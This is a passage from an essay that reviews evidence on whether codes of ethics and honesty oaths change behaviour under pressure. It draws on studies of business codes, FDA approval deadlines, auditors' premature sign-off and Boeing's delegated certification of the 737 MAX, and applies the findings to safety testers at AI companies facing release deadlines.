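Codes may also affect some people more than others, which an average would hide. Harrington (1996), in *The effect of codes of ethics and personal denial of responsibility*, asked information-systems employees to judge acts such as copying software illegally, spreading viruses and committing computer fraud. Codes had little effect overall. Employees' tendency to deny responsibility for the consequences of their actions mattered more, and the influence of a company code depended partly on its strength. Peterson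 (2002), in *Computer ethics*, similarly found that clear employer guidelines on computer use were associated with better intentions only among business professionals who did not believe strongly in universal moral rules. Those who did had highly ethical intentions with or without guidelines.

Peterson's result counts against an argument by John Ladd, a philosopher who rejected codes of professional ethics. Ladd also argued that codes are useless in practice, because good people do not need them and the people who need them will ignore them. In Peterson's study, the people who apparently needed guidelines were the ones who responded to them. But he measured only intentions, and it is easier to intend to follow a guideline than to follow it.

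*The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (Kaptein and Schwartz, 2008), the broadest survey of this research, covers 79 empirical studies, nearly all of them about company codes. Of these, 35% found codes effective, 16% found a weak positive relationship, 33% found no significant relationship and 14% had mixed results. One study found that codes could be counterproductive.

These percentages are hard to interpret. If codes did nothing and the studies were sound, only about one in forty studies should have found a significant benefit, far fewer than the 35% that did. Codes may have a small effect that most of the studies were too small to detect reliably, or they may do nothing and many of the studies may have been biased in their favour. Bias is a real concern because 61% of the studies asked people for their perceptions and only four used fairly objective records, such as the number of civil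 actions against companies or their share prices. Kaptein and Schwartz note that questionnaires generally gave more positive results than other methods. In one survey, 91% of managers were satisfied with their own company's code, which doesn't show that the code worked.

Kaptein and Schwartz are equally critical of the negative studies. Many of these asked students to make decisions immediately after reading a code, which they consider a simplistic picture of how codes influence people. Employees may absorb a code over years through training, conversations and the occasional disciplinary case. The same criticism applies to the ACM experiment, which came a decade later.

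One of the few studies to measure behaviour over time took place at Schiphol Airport in the Netherlands. Six months after the airport introduced a code, damage to its vehicles had fallen by 25%. However, Kaptein was one of the researchers. The study also apparently had no comparable group without a code, so anything else that changed at the airport in those months could have contributed to the fall.

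### A boss's order and the threat of punishment

A 1982 experiment comes closer to what happened at Thiokol. Participants imagined that their boss had made a large error in a financial report, which showed a project making a major profit when it would only break even. The boss asked them to sign the false version and destroy the real figures. Some participants learned that the company code had no rule for this situation, while others learned that it promised amnesty to any employee who told the boss's superior the truth. The two groups' decisions differed by only 3%.

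The experimenters concluded that codes are not very effective. Kaptein and Schwartz object that the experiment shows only that a manager has more influence than a code. Even so, that suggests codes offer little protection against release pressure, which usually reaches a reviewer through a manager. The amnesty clause was also more specific than anything in ACM's code. But participants may have doubted that a written promise of amnesty would protect them from an angry boss.

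Managers can also encourage ethical behaviour. In a 1979 laboratory study, 165 business students ran a simulated sales operation and repeatedly decided whether to pay kickbacks. Those who received a letter from the company president supporting ethical behaviour acted more ethically than those whose letter did not mention ethics. In another experiment, students worked through a tray of office documents, and a code affected their decisions only if it came with sanctions.

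Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, broadly agree that enforcement matters but disagree about whether a code alone has an effect. *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime* (Schell-Busey, 2009) found that codes, enforcement and support from top management all had significant positive effects on ethical decisions and behaviour. A larger analysis by Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño (2010), drawing on more than thirty years of research, separated having a code from enforcing it. It found no detectable effect from having a code, but a strong association between enforcement and fewer unethical choices.

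The result on enforcement is less secure than it may seem. *Good apples in good barrels* notes that it comes from a limited number of studies. Companies that enforce their codes probably also choose better managers and listen to complaints, and employees who think well of their employer may overestimate how strictly it enforces its rules. The article also found that conscientious people respond more to enforcement, whereas Peterson found that guidelines helped people with weaker moral convictions. A company may therefore need both clear rules and enforcement to influence both groups.

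The meta-analyses offer little reason to expect professional societies' codes to change decisions, because the societies seldom enforce them, as ACM's small number of investigations shows. *Ethical codes of conduct and organizational context* (2001) directly compares company codes with professional codes. Employees of organisations with company codes perceived less wrongdoing at work but were no more likely to report what they saw. Professional codes made no difference to perceived wrongdoing or to reporting. The study was not an experiment, and organisations that adopt company codes may have behaved better beforehand. But the result on reporting is discouraging for both kinds of code, because a safety review often depends on someone being willing to report a problem.

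*Corporate Ethical Codes* (2008), a review of studies published since 2000, reaches the more hopeful conclusion that codes can shape behaviour if companies communicate them well and make them part of their culture. This is plausible, but a company whose culture already supports the code might behave much the same without it.

### Reminders of moral rules

A code might work by reminding people, at the right moment, of standards they already accept. In 2008 Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely published a famous experiment that seemed to show that such reminders could be powerful. They asked 229 people to write down either as many of the Ten Commandments as they could remember or ten books they had read in high school. Everyone then had four minutes to search grids of numbers for pairs that added up to ten. Two people, chosen at random, would receive $10 for each grid they reported solving.

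Half the participants handed in their worksheets, so they could not exaggerate without being caught. They solved about three grids on average, whichever list they had written. The others kept their worksheets and reported their own scores. Among them, people who had listed books claimed an average of 4.22 grids, while those who had recalled the commandments claimed 2.77, so the reminder appeared to have eliminated cheating.

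Other laboratories did not find the effect when they repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) coordinated 25 laboratories for *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, using a single plan that the original researchers had approved. The main analysis covered 4,674 students at 19 of the laboratories. Among those who could cheat, people who had recalled the commandments claimed 0.11 more grids on average than people who had listed books, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more.

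This null result is far more informative than the one for ACM's code, because the interval excludes any reduction much larger than a tenth of a grid, whereas the original experiment found a reduction of 1.45 grids. A general moral reminder therefore seems to have almost no effect in this task. The replication did not repeat another experiment in the 2008 paper, in which students signed a statement that the study fell under their university's honour system. Neither university had an honour code at the time, but the statement is still closer to a professional code than the Ten Commandments are, because it presented the task as subject to an institution's own rules.

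### Signing an oath

An oath, unlike a reminder, requires the person to make a commitment. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest trial, in which 21,506 people in the United Kingdom and the United States played an online game where they could gain real money by evading tax. The researchers compared 21 oaths, which 44 experts had helped to propose and select, with no oath. Each version had nearly a thousand participants on average, about twenty times as many as the group of professionals who saw ACM's code.

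Ten of the 21 oaths significantly improved tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The others had no clear effect. Neither experts nor laypeople correctly predicted which oaths would work best, although the experts came closer. A committee drafting a code for AI testers should therefore be wary of trusting its own sense of which wording is most persuasive, and could first test several versions on a few thousand people.

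These effects are compatible with the ACM result, and their size also helps explain it. If reading a code influenced developers about as much as the successful oaths influenced taxpayers, an experiment that could reliably detect only differences of 27 points or more would nearly always miss the effect.

Other experiments suggest an effect of about the same size. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* combines several studies and reports a small reduction, equivalent to dishonesty falling from 50% to about 44%, which is much smaller than earlier meta-analyses had suggested. In one of the studies the oath increased dishonesty, perhaps because people resented having to take it. Earlier research also often found no benefit, especially outside the laboratory.

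The experiment in *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* found a larger but less certain effect. Participants sent messages to a partner and could earn money by lying. Without an oath, 56% of messages were dishonest, compared with 41% when participants had the chance to sign a promise to tell the truth. The p-value was .070 even on a one-sided test, which counts only changes in the expected direction. The oath was much better at preventing selfish lies, which cost the partner money, than lies that benefited both players. This distinction could matter for a product launch. A tester who signs a misleading report may please the manager and keep their bonus, so the lie benefits them both, while any harm falls on users they will never meet.

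In all these games, participants knew the truth and only had to decide whether to report it. Such an oath might stop our tester from certifying that all ninety tests were complete when only thirty were. It would help less if the manager admitted that sixty tests were missing and argued that thirty were enough, because the tester could agree without lying. Robert Lund's change of mind before the Challenger launch seems closer to the second case, at least by his own account.

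Participants also took their oaths shortly before the decision, whereas a professional may have accepted a code years earlier and forgotten most of it. An AI company could address this by putting a short declaration on the approval form, listing which tests were complete and which were not. The Psychologist reported that the trial's researchers described oaths as cheap and accepted that audits or punishment might also work in some settings. A company could easily combine a declaration with an audit of the test records.

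### Private judgement and shared refusal

These experiments suggest that reading a code is unlikely to greatly change what most people decide on their own. An effect of a few percentage points is still plausible, particularly if the code asks for a specific commitment. Publishing a code probably won't make a reviewer who gives in to pressure stand firm.

Michael Davis could accept all of this, because his argument concerns what engineers can expect of one another. The experiments were designed in a way that mostly removed such expectations, since participants answered alone and nobody could take over the decision if they refused. The ACM experiment came slightly closer to including them, because participants shown the code learned that it was the backbone of their company's culture, but their colleagues were still hypothetical.

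Even a small effect on each reviewer could matter more in a group. In the earlier example, three reviewers each refused half the time, and the review held 12.5% of the time. If an oath raised each reviewer's probability of refusing by 8.5 points, the most that any oath achieved in the tax game, the review would hold 20% of the time. Davis's argument implies a larger improvement, because reviewers should have more reason to keep a commitment when they know their colleagues have made it too. In the studies that combined several oath experiments, a feeling of commitment to another individual did not affect dishonesty. This is only mild evidence against Davis, because loyalty to one partner is different from confidence that a whole profession will refuse.

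Each person in the experiments made a few separate decisions in a single session, so the results also reveal little about whether standards loosen gradually, for example over ten product releases. The research on enforcement and the experiment with the dishonest boss lend some support to the sceptics' view that reviewers need formal powers, although neither gave anyone the authority to stop a release.

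Researchers could test Davis's argument by randomly assigning whole teams to one of two conditions. Each team would have three reviewers and a manager who needed one signature, and everyone would earn a bonus if a possibly faulty product shipped on time. In some teams, the reviewers would read a code privately. In the others, they would also know that their colleagues had accepted it. If knowing this raised the share of teams in which all three reviewers refused to sign from 12.5% to 20%, an experiment would need roughly 375 teams of each kind, or about 2,250 reviewers, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. McNamara and colleagues paid $4,000 to recruit their 105 professionals. At that rate, recruiting 2,250 experienced developers would cost about $86,000, before any bonuses.

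## Whether professionals with a code hold their standards at a deadline

Unlike the participants in these experiments, drug reviewers and auditors have real deadlines and careers to lose, and researchers can study the results of their work years later. Many reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are doctors or pharmacists, whose professional codes direct them to put patients first. Accountants' codes require due care and forbid them to knowingly sign false statements.

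### The deadlines of 1992

For two decades before 1992, the FDA could take as long as it liked to review a new drug. Critics complained more about how slowly it approved drugs than about the ones it rejected. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 was a bargain between the agency, Congress, drug companies and patient groups. Companies would pay fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA would review nine out of ten applications by a deadline. Reviewers had six months for a "priority" drug, which promised a significant improvement on existing treatments, and twelve months for any other. A 1997 law cut the twelve-month deadline to ten. If the FDA missed its targets, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees that paid its staff.

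Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, examined how review deadlines changed the timing of approvals, using 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug that was still waiting. Under the six-month deadline, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month the rate had fallen twelvefold. Before the deadlines existed, approval was less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth or the eighth. For other drugs, the approval rate peaked in the twelfth month when the deadline was twelve months, and in the tenth when the deadline was changed to ten. That shift is hard to explain by anything except the deadline.

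The rush of approvals before the deadline could have happened without reviewers lowering their standards, since people often finish good work just before it is due. A reviewer with doubts about a drug could also meet the deadline by sending the application back to the company.

### Were the last-minute approvals less safe?

In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. About 14% of the near-deadline drugs, compared with 3% of the others, left the market for safety reasons or received a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

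Researchers usually express such a difference as an odds ratio, which is one group's odds divided by the other's. If 14 drugs in 100 have a problem, the odds are 14 to 86. The two groups' percentages give an odds ratio of about 5.

The FDA found errors in Carpenter's data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter conceded "we omitted four or five of the black box warnings" but replied that the agency had missed many too. His corrected rates were 15% of the 88 drugs approved soon before deadlines and 5% of the 226 others, which lowers the odds ratio to a little over 3. The FDA published its own list, with the same number of drugs in each group, and found no statistically significant difference in withdrawals (p = 0.19) or warnings (p = 0.395).

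| Later safety problem | Approved just before the deadline (88 drugs) | Approved at other times (226 drugs) | Whose count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn for safety | 5.7% | 2.7% | FDA |
| New black-box warning | 11.4% | 8.4% | FDA |
| Either | 15% | 10% | Calculated from the FDA's lists |
| Either | 15% | 5% | Carpenter's correction |

The last two rows show that the two sides agreed about the near-deadline drugs. They disagreed only about the comparison group, where the FDA listed 23 drugs with a problem and Carpenter's 5% implies about 11, a difference of roughly a dozen.

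The answer also depended on which warnings should count. Seven of the FDA's 23 drugs were antidepressants or antipsychotics that received warnings in 2005 or 2006, when the agency was adding warnings to whole classes of these medicines. Such class-wide warnings are little evidence of how carefully the agency reviewed a particular drug. But the near-deadline group includes similar cases, such as the diabetes drugs Avandia and Actos, which received their warnings on the same day in August 2007. It also includes the antibiotic Trovan twice, because the drug came in two chemical forms.

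The FDA's result is weak evidence that deadlines did no harm. It is based on only 11 withdrawals, and the figures are compatible with odds of withdrawal for near-deadline drugs anywhere from a third lower to more than seven times higher.

Carpenter and colleagues studied the question again in 2012, using 337 drugs. They adjusted for the disease each drug treated, the year, the company's experience, whether the drug had priority status and how many drugs for the same disease already existed. Approval near the deadline was associated with more safety alerts and with higher odds of a new black-box warning (odds ratio 3.27) and a safety withdrawal (odds ratio 6.92). The withdrawal estimate is very imprecise, with a standard error that implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 32.

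Carpenter and colleagues' comparison has another weakness. The drugs approved at other times include many that the FDA had sent back at least once, which gave their makers longer to answer questions and supply data. The antidepressant Cymbalta, for example, took almost 33 months and three rounds of review. Such drugs could be safer, or have better labels, even if nobody rushed the reviews of near-deadline drugs. Carpenter and colleagues partly addressed this by also comparing near-deadline drugs with drugs approved before 1992 after a similar review time, and they report that the results supported their conclusion.

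Their explanation for the harm is that reviewers usually settle the label in the final weeks of a review. Doctors use the label to learn which doses are safe and which patients should not take the drug, so a hurried label can make an otherwise acceptable drug dangerous. In 2003 FDA staff told government inspectors that they were rushing to finish labels and had too little time to consult outside advisers. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee. It is less clear whether this was especially true of near-deadline drugs, since the difference was significant in only one of two models.

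Economists at the FDA rejected the 2012 findings too. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli wrote that the analysis left out obvious confounding variables and contained clear errors. After cleaning the data and using other control variables, they found the link "neither robust nor statistically significant". In 2017 Schick, Nardinelli and other FDA officials published *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, which covered more than 200 drugs submitted since November 1997. RAPS, a society for people who work in drug regulation, reported that in that study closeness to the deadline did not predict warnings or withdrawals.

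These critics were defending their employer, but Carpenter was also defending his own work. The 2017 study does not settle the matter, partly because it again had only 11 withdrawals. It also excluded three of the five near-deadline withdrawals in the earlier dispute (Baycol, Rezulin and Raxar), because companies had submitted those drugs in 1996, before the study's starting date. There is strong evidence that deadlines changed when the FDA approved drugs and suggestive evidence that they made those drugs less safe, but the size of any effect is very uncertain.

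### Rushing without an official deadline

Reviewers may also hurry when no rule requires it. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea approved 18.64% of their drugs in December, compared with about 8% a month if approvals were spread evenly. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States and in the week before Lunar New Year in Asia, but neither holiday had this effect in places that do not celebrate it. The FDA's financial year ends in September, so an annual quota would not explain a peak in December. Cohen and colleagues think reviewers want to finish pending work before these dates.

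Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs approved at other times, in both the United States and the EU. The difference was larger in years when regulators had left more of their approvals until December. This is consistent with rushed reviews, but the American estimate was significant only at the 10% level once the researchers adjusted for disease and year. Drugs that more people take also get more reports. Adjusting for the size of the American market did not change the result, though such adjustments are rarely complete.

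They also tested whether companies timed their applications to get a lenient December review. Drugs whose reviews were due in December had no more reports of harm than others. This suggests that companies weren't timing their applications this way, but it also fits poorly with the main theory. A drug due in December should be more likely to be approved that month, so if December reviews were careless, this group should have shown some extra harm. The test covered only American drugs approved after 1998, and it may have been too small to detect that harm.

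Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause at least 1,400 deaths a year in the United States and the EU. They start from 77 December approvals a year and about 1,200 reports of adverse effects per drug. A 20% increase gives about 18,500 extra reports, of which 7.6% involve a death. But a report records only that someone suspected the drug, and the researchers attribute the whole increase to rushing in this calculation. The estimate also leaves out the benefit to patients of getting a drug sooner, which the researchers acknowledge they could not measure.

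There is a convincing reason why a hurried reviewer might approve a drug when rejecting it would also meet the deadline. Approvals are visible at once, and regulators boast about them. A rejection brings immediate complaints from the company and perhaps from patients, while the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear. A tester at an AI company faces a similar imbalance, because everyone notices a late launch and few people will ever hear about an accident that the delay prevented.

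### Auditors who sign for unfinished work

An auditor checks a company's accounts by following an audit programme, a list of steps such as asking a sample of customers to confirm what they owe. The accounting firm budgets a number of hours for the work, and the auditor signs each step when it is done. Premature sign-off means signing for a required step that the auditor has neither finished nor replaced with another check, without recording the omission. The equivalent for the tester would be to mark all ninety tests as complete after running thirty.

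An auditor's signing early is a clearer breach than anything the drug reviewers may have done, because the auditor knows that the record is false. A reviewer who approves a drug on its last permitted day can honestly believe that it is safe. As with the honesty oaths, a code should be strongest in such cases, because no one has to interpret words such as "appropriate" or "paramount".

Some accountants nevertheless admit to taking irregular shortcuts in audits. In *A survey of time budget pressure and irregular auditing practices*, Willett and Page surveyed people who had recently passed the final examinations of the accountancy institute for England and Wales, and found appreciable use of shortcuts similar to premature sign-off. Competition and a recession had led firms to cut the hours they charged for. When asked why they might consider such shortcuts, 60.5% of respondents cited budget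 pressure, 41.1% unimportant work and 30.3% boredom. Treating work as unimportant resembles the early stages of an erosion of standards.

Shortcuts do not seem to increase in proportion to pressure. Otley and Pierce (1996), in *Auditor time budget pressure*, surveyed practising auditors and found that misconduct became sharply more frequent as budgets approached levels the auditors considered unattainable. If AI testers behave similarly, cutting a six-week review to five weeks might do little damage, while a further cut to two could lead many of them to sign for tests they had not run. A manager who saw no harm from the first cut would have little warning of the harm from the second.

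Auditors can also respond to a tight budget by recording fewer hours than they work. *The Impact of Time Budget and Time Deadline Pressures on Audit Behaviour*, a survey of staff at all levels in Britain's four largest accounting firms, treats this under-reporting as a second sign of dysfunctional auditing, alongside premature sign-off. Suppose a step takes 50 hours, the budget allows 40, and a conscientious auditor does the whole job but records 40. The firm will conclude that 40 hours were enough and budget the same next year, perhaps for someone less willing to work unpaid. The first auditor's under-reporting can then increase the pressure on the next to sign off early.

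Release pressure usually involves a deadline, which fixes a date, rather than a time budget, which limits hours. Kelly, Margheim and Pattison asked auditors about both in *Survey On The Differential Effects Of Time Deadline Pressure*. Senior auditors had faced deadline pressure more often than budget pressure over the previous year, and most of them found it more stressful. Junior staff had experienced the two about equally. Much of the research on auditors concerns budgets, so it may understate the effects of a fixed deadline.

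All these surveys depend on what people are willing to admit. Auditors who fear discovery may deny signing early or throw the questionnaire away, so the true rate could be higher than the reported one. The link with pressure could be weaker than it looks, since someone who skipped work out of boredom has a motive to blame the budget. Counting skipped checks also gives one on petty cash the same weight as one on a company's largest debt. The audit surveys record shortcuts without establishing whether the accounts were wrong, while the drug studies measure harm that occurred but do not show whether a reviewer skipped anything.

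### What the failures reveal about a code

Neither body of research compares the same work with and without a code. FDA doctors had much the same professional duties before and after 1992, so a comparison across that date measures the effect of the deadlines. The audit surveys cover accountants and trainees who all work under professional rules. If 30% of auditors sign off early on an impossible budget, the figure without a code might be 32% or 60%, and these studies provide no way to tell which. They are still evidence against the idea that a code can keep shortcuts rare under any amount of pressure.

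The FDA can refuse any drug, and no company can overrule it, yet its deadlines changed its behaviour. This is evidence against the view that formal power is enough to protect safety reviews. Sceptics about codes could fairly answer that the agency lacked one of the safeguards they ask for, because part of its budget depended on meeting the deadlines.

Auditing offers little evidence for Michael Davis's hope that colleagues will support one another. Auditors often sign off on individual steps alone, so a colleague may never learn that a step is unfinished. Even supervisors who find out do not always act. Hyatt and Taylor (2013) found that audit supervisors were more likely to report a false sign-off when the person responsible had been under little time pressure. This leniency toward auditors under pressure is humane, but it weakens enforcement when shortcuts are most tempting.

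### Attempts to reduce the shortcuts

Accounting firms have tried to make it easier for staff to be honest. Some paid overtime for every recorded hour, others built several hundred hours of overtime into salaries, and firms also stressed the need to report all time worked. Surveys from the late 1970s to 1991 nevertheless found that under-reporting and premature sign-off stayed about as common as before. The surveys did not compare otherwise similar firms with and without these measures, so the measures may have prevented an increase. The measures also left the budgets unchanged.

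Otley and Pierce's results are more direct evidence about the budgets. Auditors' views of whether a budget was attainable depended on the fee the client expected, the audit programme and how far the senior auditor took part in setting the budget. Giving the people who do the work a say in its timetable might therefore reduce shortcuts, although a survey cannot establish that. Experience may also help. In another study, more experienced accountants were less likely to sign off work early, but this may be because those who disliked cutting corners were more likely to stay in the profession.

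For drug review, Cohen and colleagues suggest limiting any month's approvals to twice the average of the previous eleven months. They also propose a "holding tank", in which a drug approved just before a holiday or at the end of a month or year would wait for one more check after the date had passed. Neither idea has been tested. The second would delay some good drugs by a few weeks, but the reviewer making the final check would no longer be trying to finish work before the holidays.

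## What happens to company staff who certify aircraft

In American aviation, many of the people who approve a new aircraft work for the company that builds it. They act for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but the manufacturer decides their salaries and promotions. Drug reviewers work for the government, so a drug company cannot cut their pay. Aviation is also the closest thing to a legal experiment on codes of conduct, because in 2020 Congress told the FAA to require manufacturers to adopt a code of ethics that puts safety first.

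### How Boeing employees act for the regulator

Congress has allowed the aviation regulator to delegate some of its work since the 1920s. A 2005 rule extended this to whole organisations, and Boeing received its authorisation in 2009. Boeing's unit for this delegated work has more than 1,000 people, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, the 2024 report of an expert panel. These "unit members" approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft. The FAA relies on them because it doesn't have enough staff to do all the work itself (Stars and Stripes, 2021). On large aircraft, companies' own representatives routinely handle more than 90% of the certification work, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce*.

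While unit members do certification work, the law treats them as separate from Boeing and requires them to act independently of it. Boeing must give them enough authority and make sure that their other duties don't interfere. A unit member who finds that an aircraft breaks a rule can decline to approve it, which formally comes close to stop authority. But many also do ordinary engineering work for Boeing, so they may have to refuse requests from colleagues whose help they later need.

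### Pressure around the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise such a fault and respond within four seconds.

Boeing had evidence against this assumption long before the crashes. The House Transportation Committee, which investigated them, found an email from November 2012 about two pilots who had faced the fault in a simulator. One reacted in about four seconds, but the other took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". The engineer who wrote the email asked whether Boeing should give the fault that rating, which brings stricter design rules, because some pilots might not react quickly enough.

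Between 2015 and 2018, Boeing staff repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents, in almost the same words. They kept the lower rating of "hazardous", assuming pilots would be trained to recognise the fault. Yet Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the training manuals, according to a letter from two of the committee's leaders, DeFazio and Larsen.

At least four of the employees who represented the FAA had prepared, reviewed, approved or received these documents. The committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA about the ten-second result. IEEE's code requires members to disclose promptly anything that might endanger the public, which seems to include this result. But it is unclear whether these employees recognised the danger. They saw the same finding in successive versions, always with the lower rating, and may have stopped noticing it, as in the normalisation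 of deviance at NASA.

A survey that Boeing carried out in November 2016, at the height of work on certifying the MAX, provides more direct evidence of pressure. A whistleblower gave it to the committee. More than 520 of the employees who represented the FAA took part, and 39% of them, or about 200 people, believed they had experienced undue pressure. Of those, 80% had experienced it more than once. Respondents blamed heavy workloads, tight schedules and their dual role, among other things. DeFazio and Larsen add that 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported undue pressure.

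When the committee asked Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, about the 39%, he replied that 97% of respondents knew how to report undue pressure. Together, the figures suggest that ignorance of the procedure was not the main problem. But the survey covered Boeing's representatives generally, so it doesn't show how many of the 200 worked on the MAX. It also measured perceptions and doesn't establish that anyone approved something they thought unsafe.

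People outside the unit felt the pressure too. In the summer of 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, urged Boeing to pause production because workers were strained and too many jobs were unfinished. Boeing did not change the production rate. Pierson retired, and in February 2019 he wrote to every member of the board, but nobody replied. The second crash came less than three weeks later. The committee found no evidence that the production problems he described had caused either crash. Still, his experience is discouraging for anyone who hopes that an employee can protect safety just by telling the company's most senior people.

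### What an expert panel found in 2024

The law that Congress passed in December 2020 also required an expert panel to examine Boeing's safety culture. Between March 2023 and February 2024, the panel, which included specialists from NASA and the FAA, conducted more than 250 interviews and studied seven surveys and over 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents. It produced 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

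Boeing had already separated the unit's management from the design engineers and business divisions in 2021, and in 2022 it had appointed an ombudsperson to advise unit members. The panel agreed that the restructuring had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation. However, managers could still punish unit members through their salaries and through furlough rankings, which help determine whom the company sends home without pay when work is short. Some unit members said that after they raised concerns, their leaders treated them differently or gave them new assignments they had not asked for.

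After the reorganisation, some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. The supervisor who decided an engineer's pay also took part in Boeing's yearly assessment of how well each engineer in the unit performed the FAA's work. An engineer who had delayed that supervisor's project could reasonably worry about the assessment.

Boeing's anonymous reporting channel, Speak Up, did not solve this problem. Employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. The panel could not verify that managers recorded and resolved these concerns systematically. The people with power over an employee's pay and promotion might also have to investigate that employee's report. Employees who did file a report did not always learn the outcome.

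The panel also heard of cases in which Boeing bypassed a refusal by going to FAA managers, who made agreements with the company that overruled unit members and the FAA's own oversight team without consulting either. Protecting unit members from retaliation would not have helped in these cases, because Boeing did not need to change their minds. An AI company could do the same if a regulator let it appeal privately against its own testers.

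Boeing executives had only a small financial reason to put safety first. In the company's 2023 message to shareholders, its chairman wrote that "safety remains paramount", using the word that appears in most engineering codes. By the panel's calculation, product safety accounted for about 4% of executives' 2022 bonuses. It made up a third of an operational score with a weight of 15%, so it contributed 5 percentage points to a total award of 116% of target. A separate long-term scheme also required executives to complete safety training, but it rewarded attendance.

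The panel worked mainly from interviews, so its report is better evidence that these problems existed than of how common they were. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. The panel also asked Boeing for figures on whether its reforms were working. Boeing did not provide any, and the panel concluded that the company was not actively monitoring the reforms' effects.

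### A code of ethics required by law

The 2020 law required the FAA to mandate safety management systems for companies that both design and produce aircraft. Such a system is a set of procedures for finding hazards, judging how serious they are and checking that the remedies work. The law also required the system to include a code of ethics "which clarifies that safety is the organization's highest priority". Boeing had told the FAA in 2009 that it expected a formal system to bring only small benefits, and that companies should adopt one voluntarily.

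The FAA proposed a rule in January 2023 and published the final version in April 2024. The code it requires must apply to all employees, including managers and officers, according to the FAA's *Significant Part 5 Changes* (2024). Congress had asked for a code only from manufacturers. The FAA extended the requirement to airlines, charter companies and air-tour operators because it did not want to imply that only some aviation companies should put safety first.

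Each company writes its own code but cannot remove the required sentence. This makes the code more permanent than most company codes, though it contains much less than a professional code. The required sentence does not require employees to refuse unsafe work or to report a manager who pressures them, and it does not specify how much testing is enough.

Several companies and trade associations objected even to that sentence, according to the FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024). Piper Aircraft and the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) wanted to call safety a "core value" instead. NBAA argued that companies are not in the business of manufacturing safety, and that their highest priority is to stay in business by maximising profit while controlling risk appropriately. NBAA was candid, and a manager under release pressure might reason in much the same way.

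Two manufacturers' associations were more worried that a court or inspector might treat the sentence as a new standard of care, a higher level of caution that a company could be liable for not meeting. They asked the FAA to let companies name compliance with the existing safety standards as their highest priority. Collins Aerospace pointed out that the FAA sometimes lets aircraft keep flying for a while with certain known defects, which seems inconsistent with putting safety above everything else.

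The FAA kept the wording but replied that the code "does not create a new standard of care" or a new performance requirement. The code does create an expectation that companies will put safety ahead of other concerns, but they don't need a separate document or the title "Code of Ethics". The FAA also wrote that safety "must not be compromised" when it conflicts with other considerations, but that companies need only reduce risk to "acceptable levels". A manager and a unit member could therefore both accept the code and still disagree about whether an aircraft's risk was acceptable, just as engineers disagree about the word "paramount".

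The FAA defended the requirement by arguing that employees will probably put safety first if they see their managers doing so. That is plausible, but the FAA cited no study of whether a written code makes managers put safety first. The expert panel also had doubts, remarking that regulating how companies carry out such a phrase "may be challenging".

The rule took effect on 28 May 2024. It gave manufacturers six months to submit a plan and three years, until May 2027, to put the whole system into practice. The final deadline is more than six years after Congress passed the law.

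Boeing's own wording moved in the opposite direction during this period. Its April 2022 safety policy included "we make safety our top priority". In August 2023, seven months after the FAA proposed to require almost exactly that, Boeing changed it to "safety is our foundation". It reissued the policy with the new phrase in January 2024. The panel recorded the change without giving a reason, though Boeing may have thought a foundation more permanent than a priority. The new phrase does not establish whether safety comes before a delivery date, which a unit member needs to know when arguing with a manager about one.

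In its sustainability report, Boeing (2026) still called safety "the foundation of everything we do". This does not breach the rule, because the deadline has not passed and a sustainability report is not the company's safety policy. According to the report, all employees also sign Boeing's Code of Conduct every year and promise to follow the law and company policy. Unlike the oaths in the honesty experiments, this signature may come months before any dispute.

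### What has improved since the crashes

The best figures on pressure come from surveys of the unit members. Levin reported the 2021 result in *Boeing employees' safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*. Aviation Week compared the 2019 and 2022 surveys, and Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025) gives the figures for 2023 and 2024.

| Survey | Who ran it | Response | Perceived pressure or interference | Worried about reporting it |
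|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Boeing | More than 520 people | 39% | 29% |
| 2019 | Boeing | 60% | 40.1% | 37.1% |
| 2021 | FAA | – | 35% (conflicts of interest or lack of independence) | – |
| 2022 | Outside company | 71% | 13.9% | 24.1% |
| 2023 | Outside company | – | 12.1% | – |
| 2024 | Outside company | 67% | 8.9% | – |

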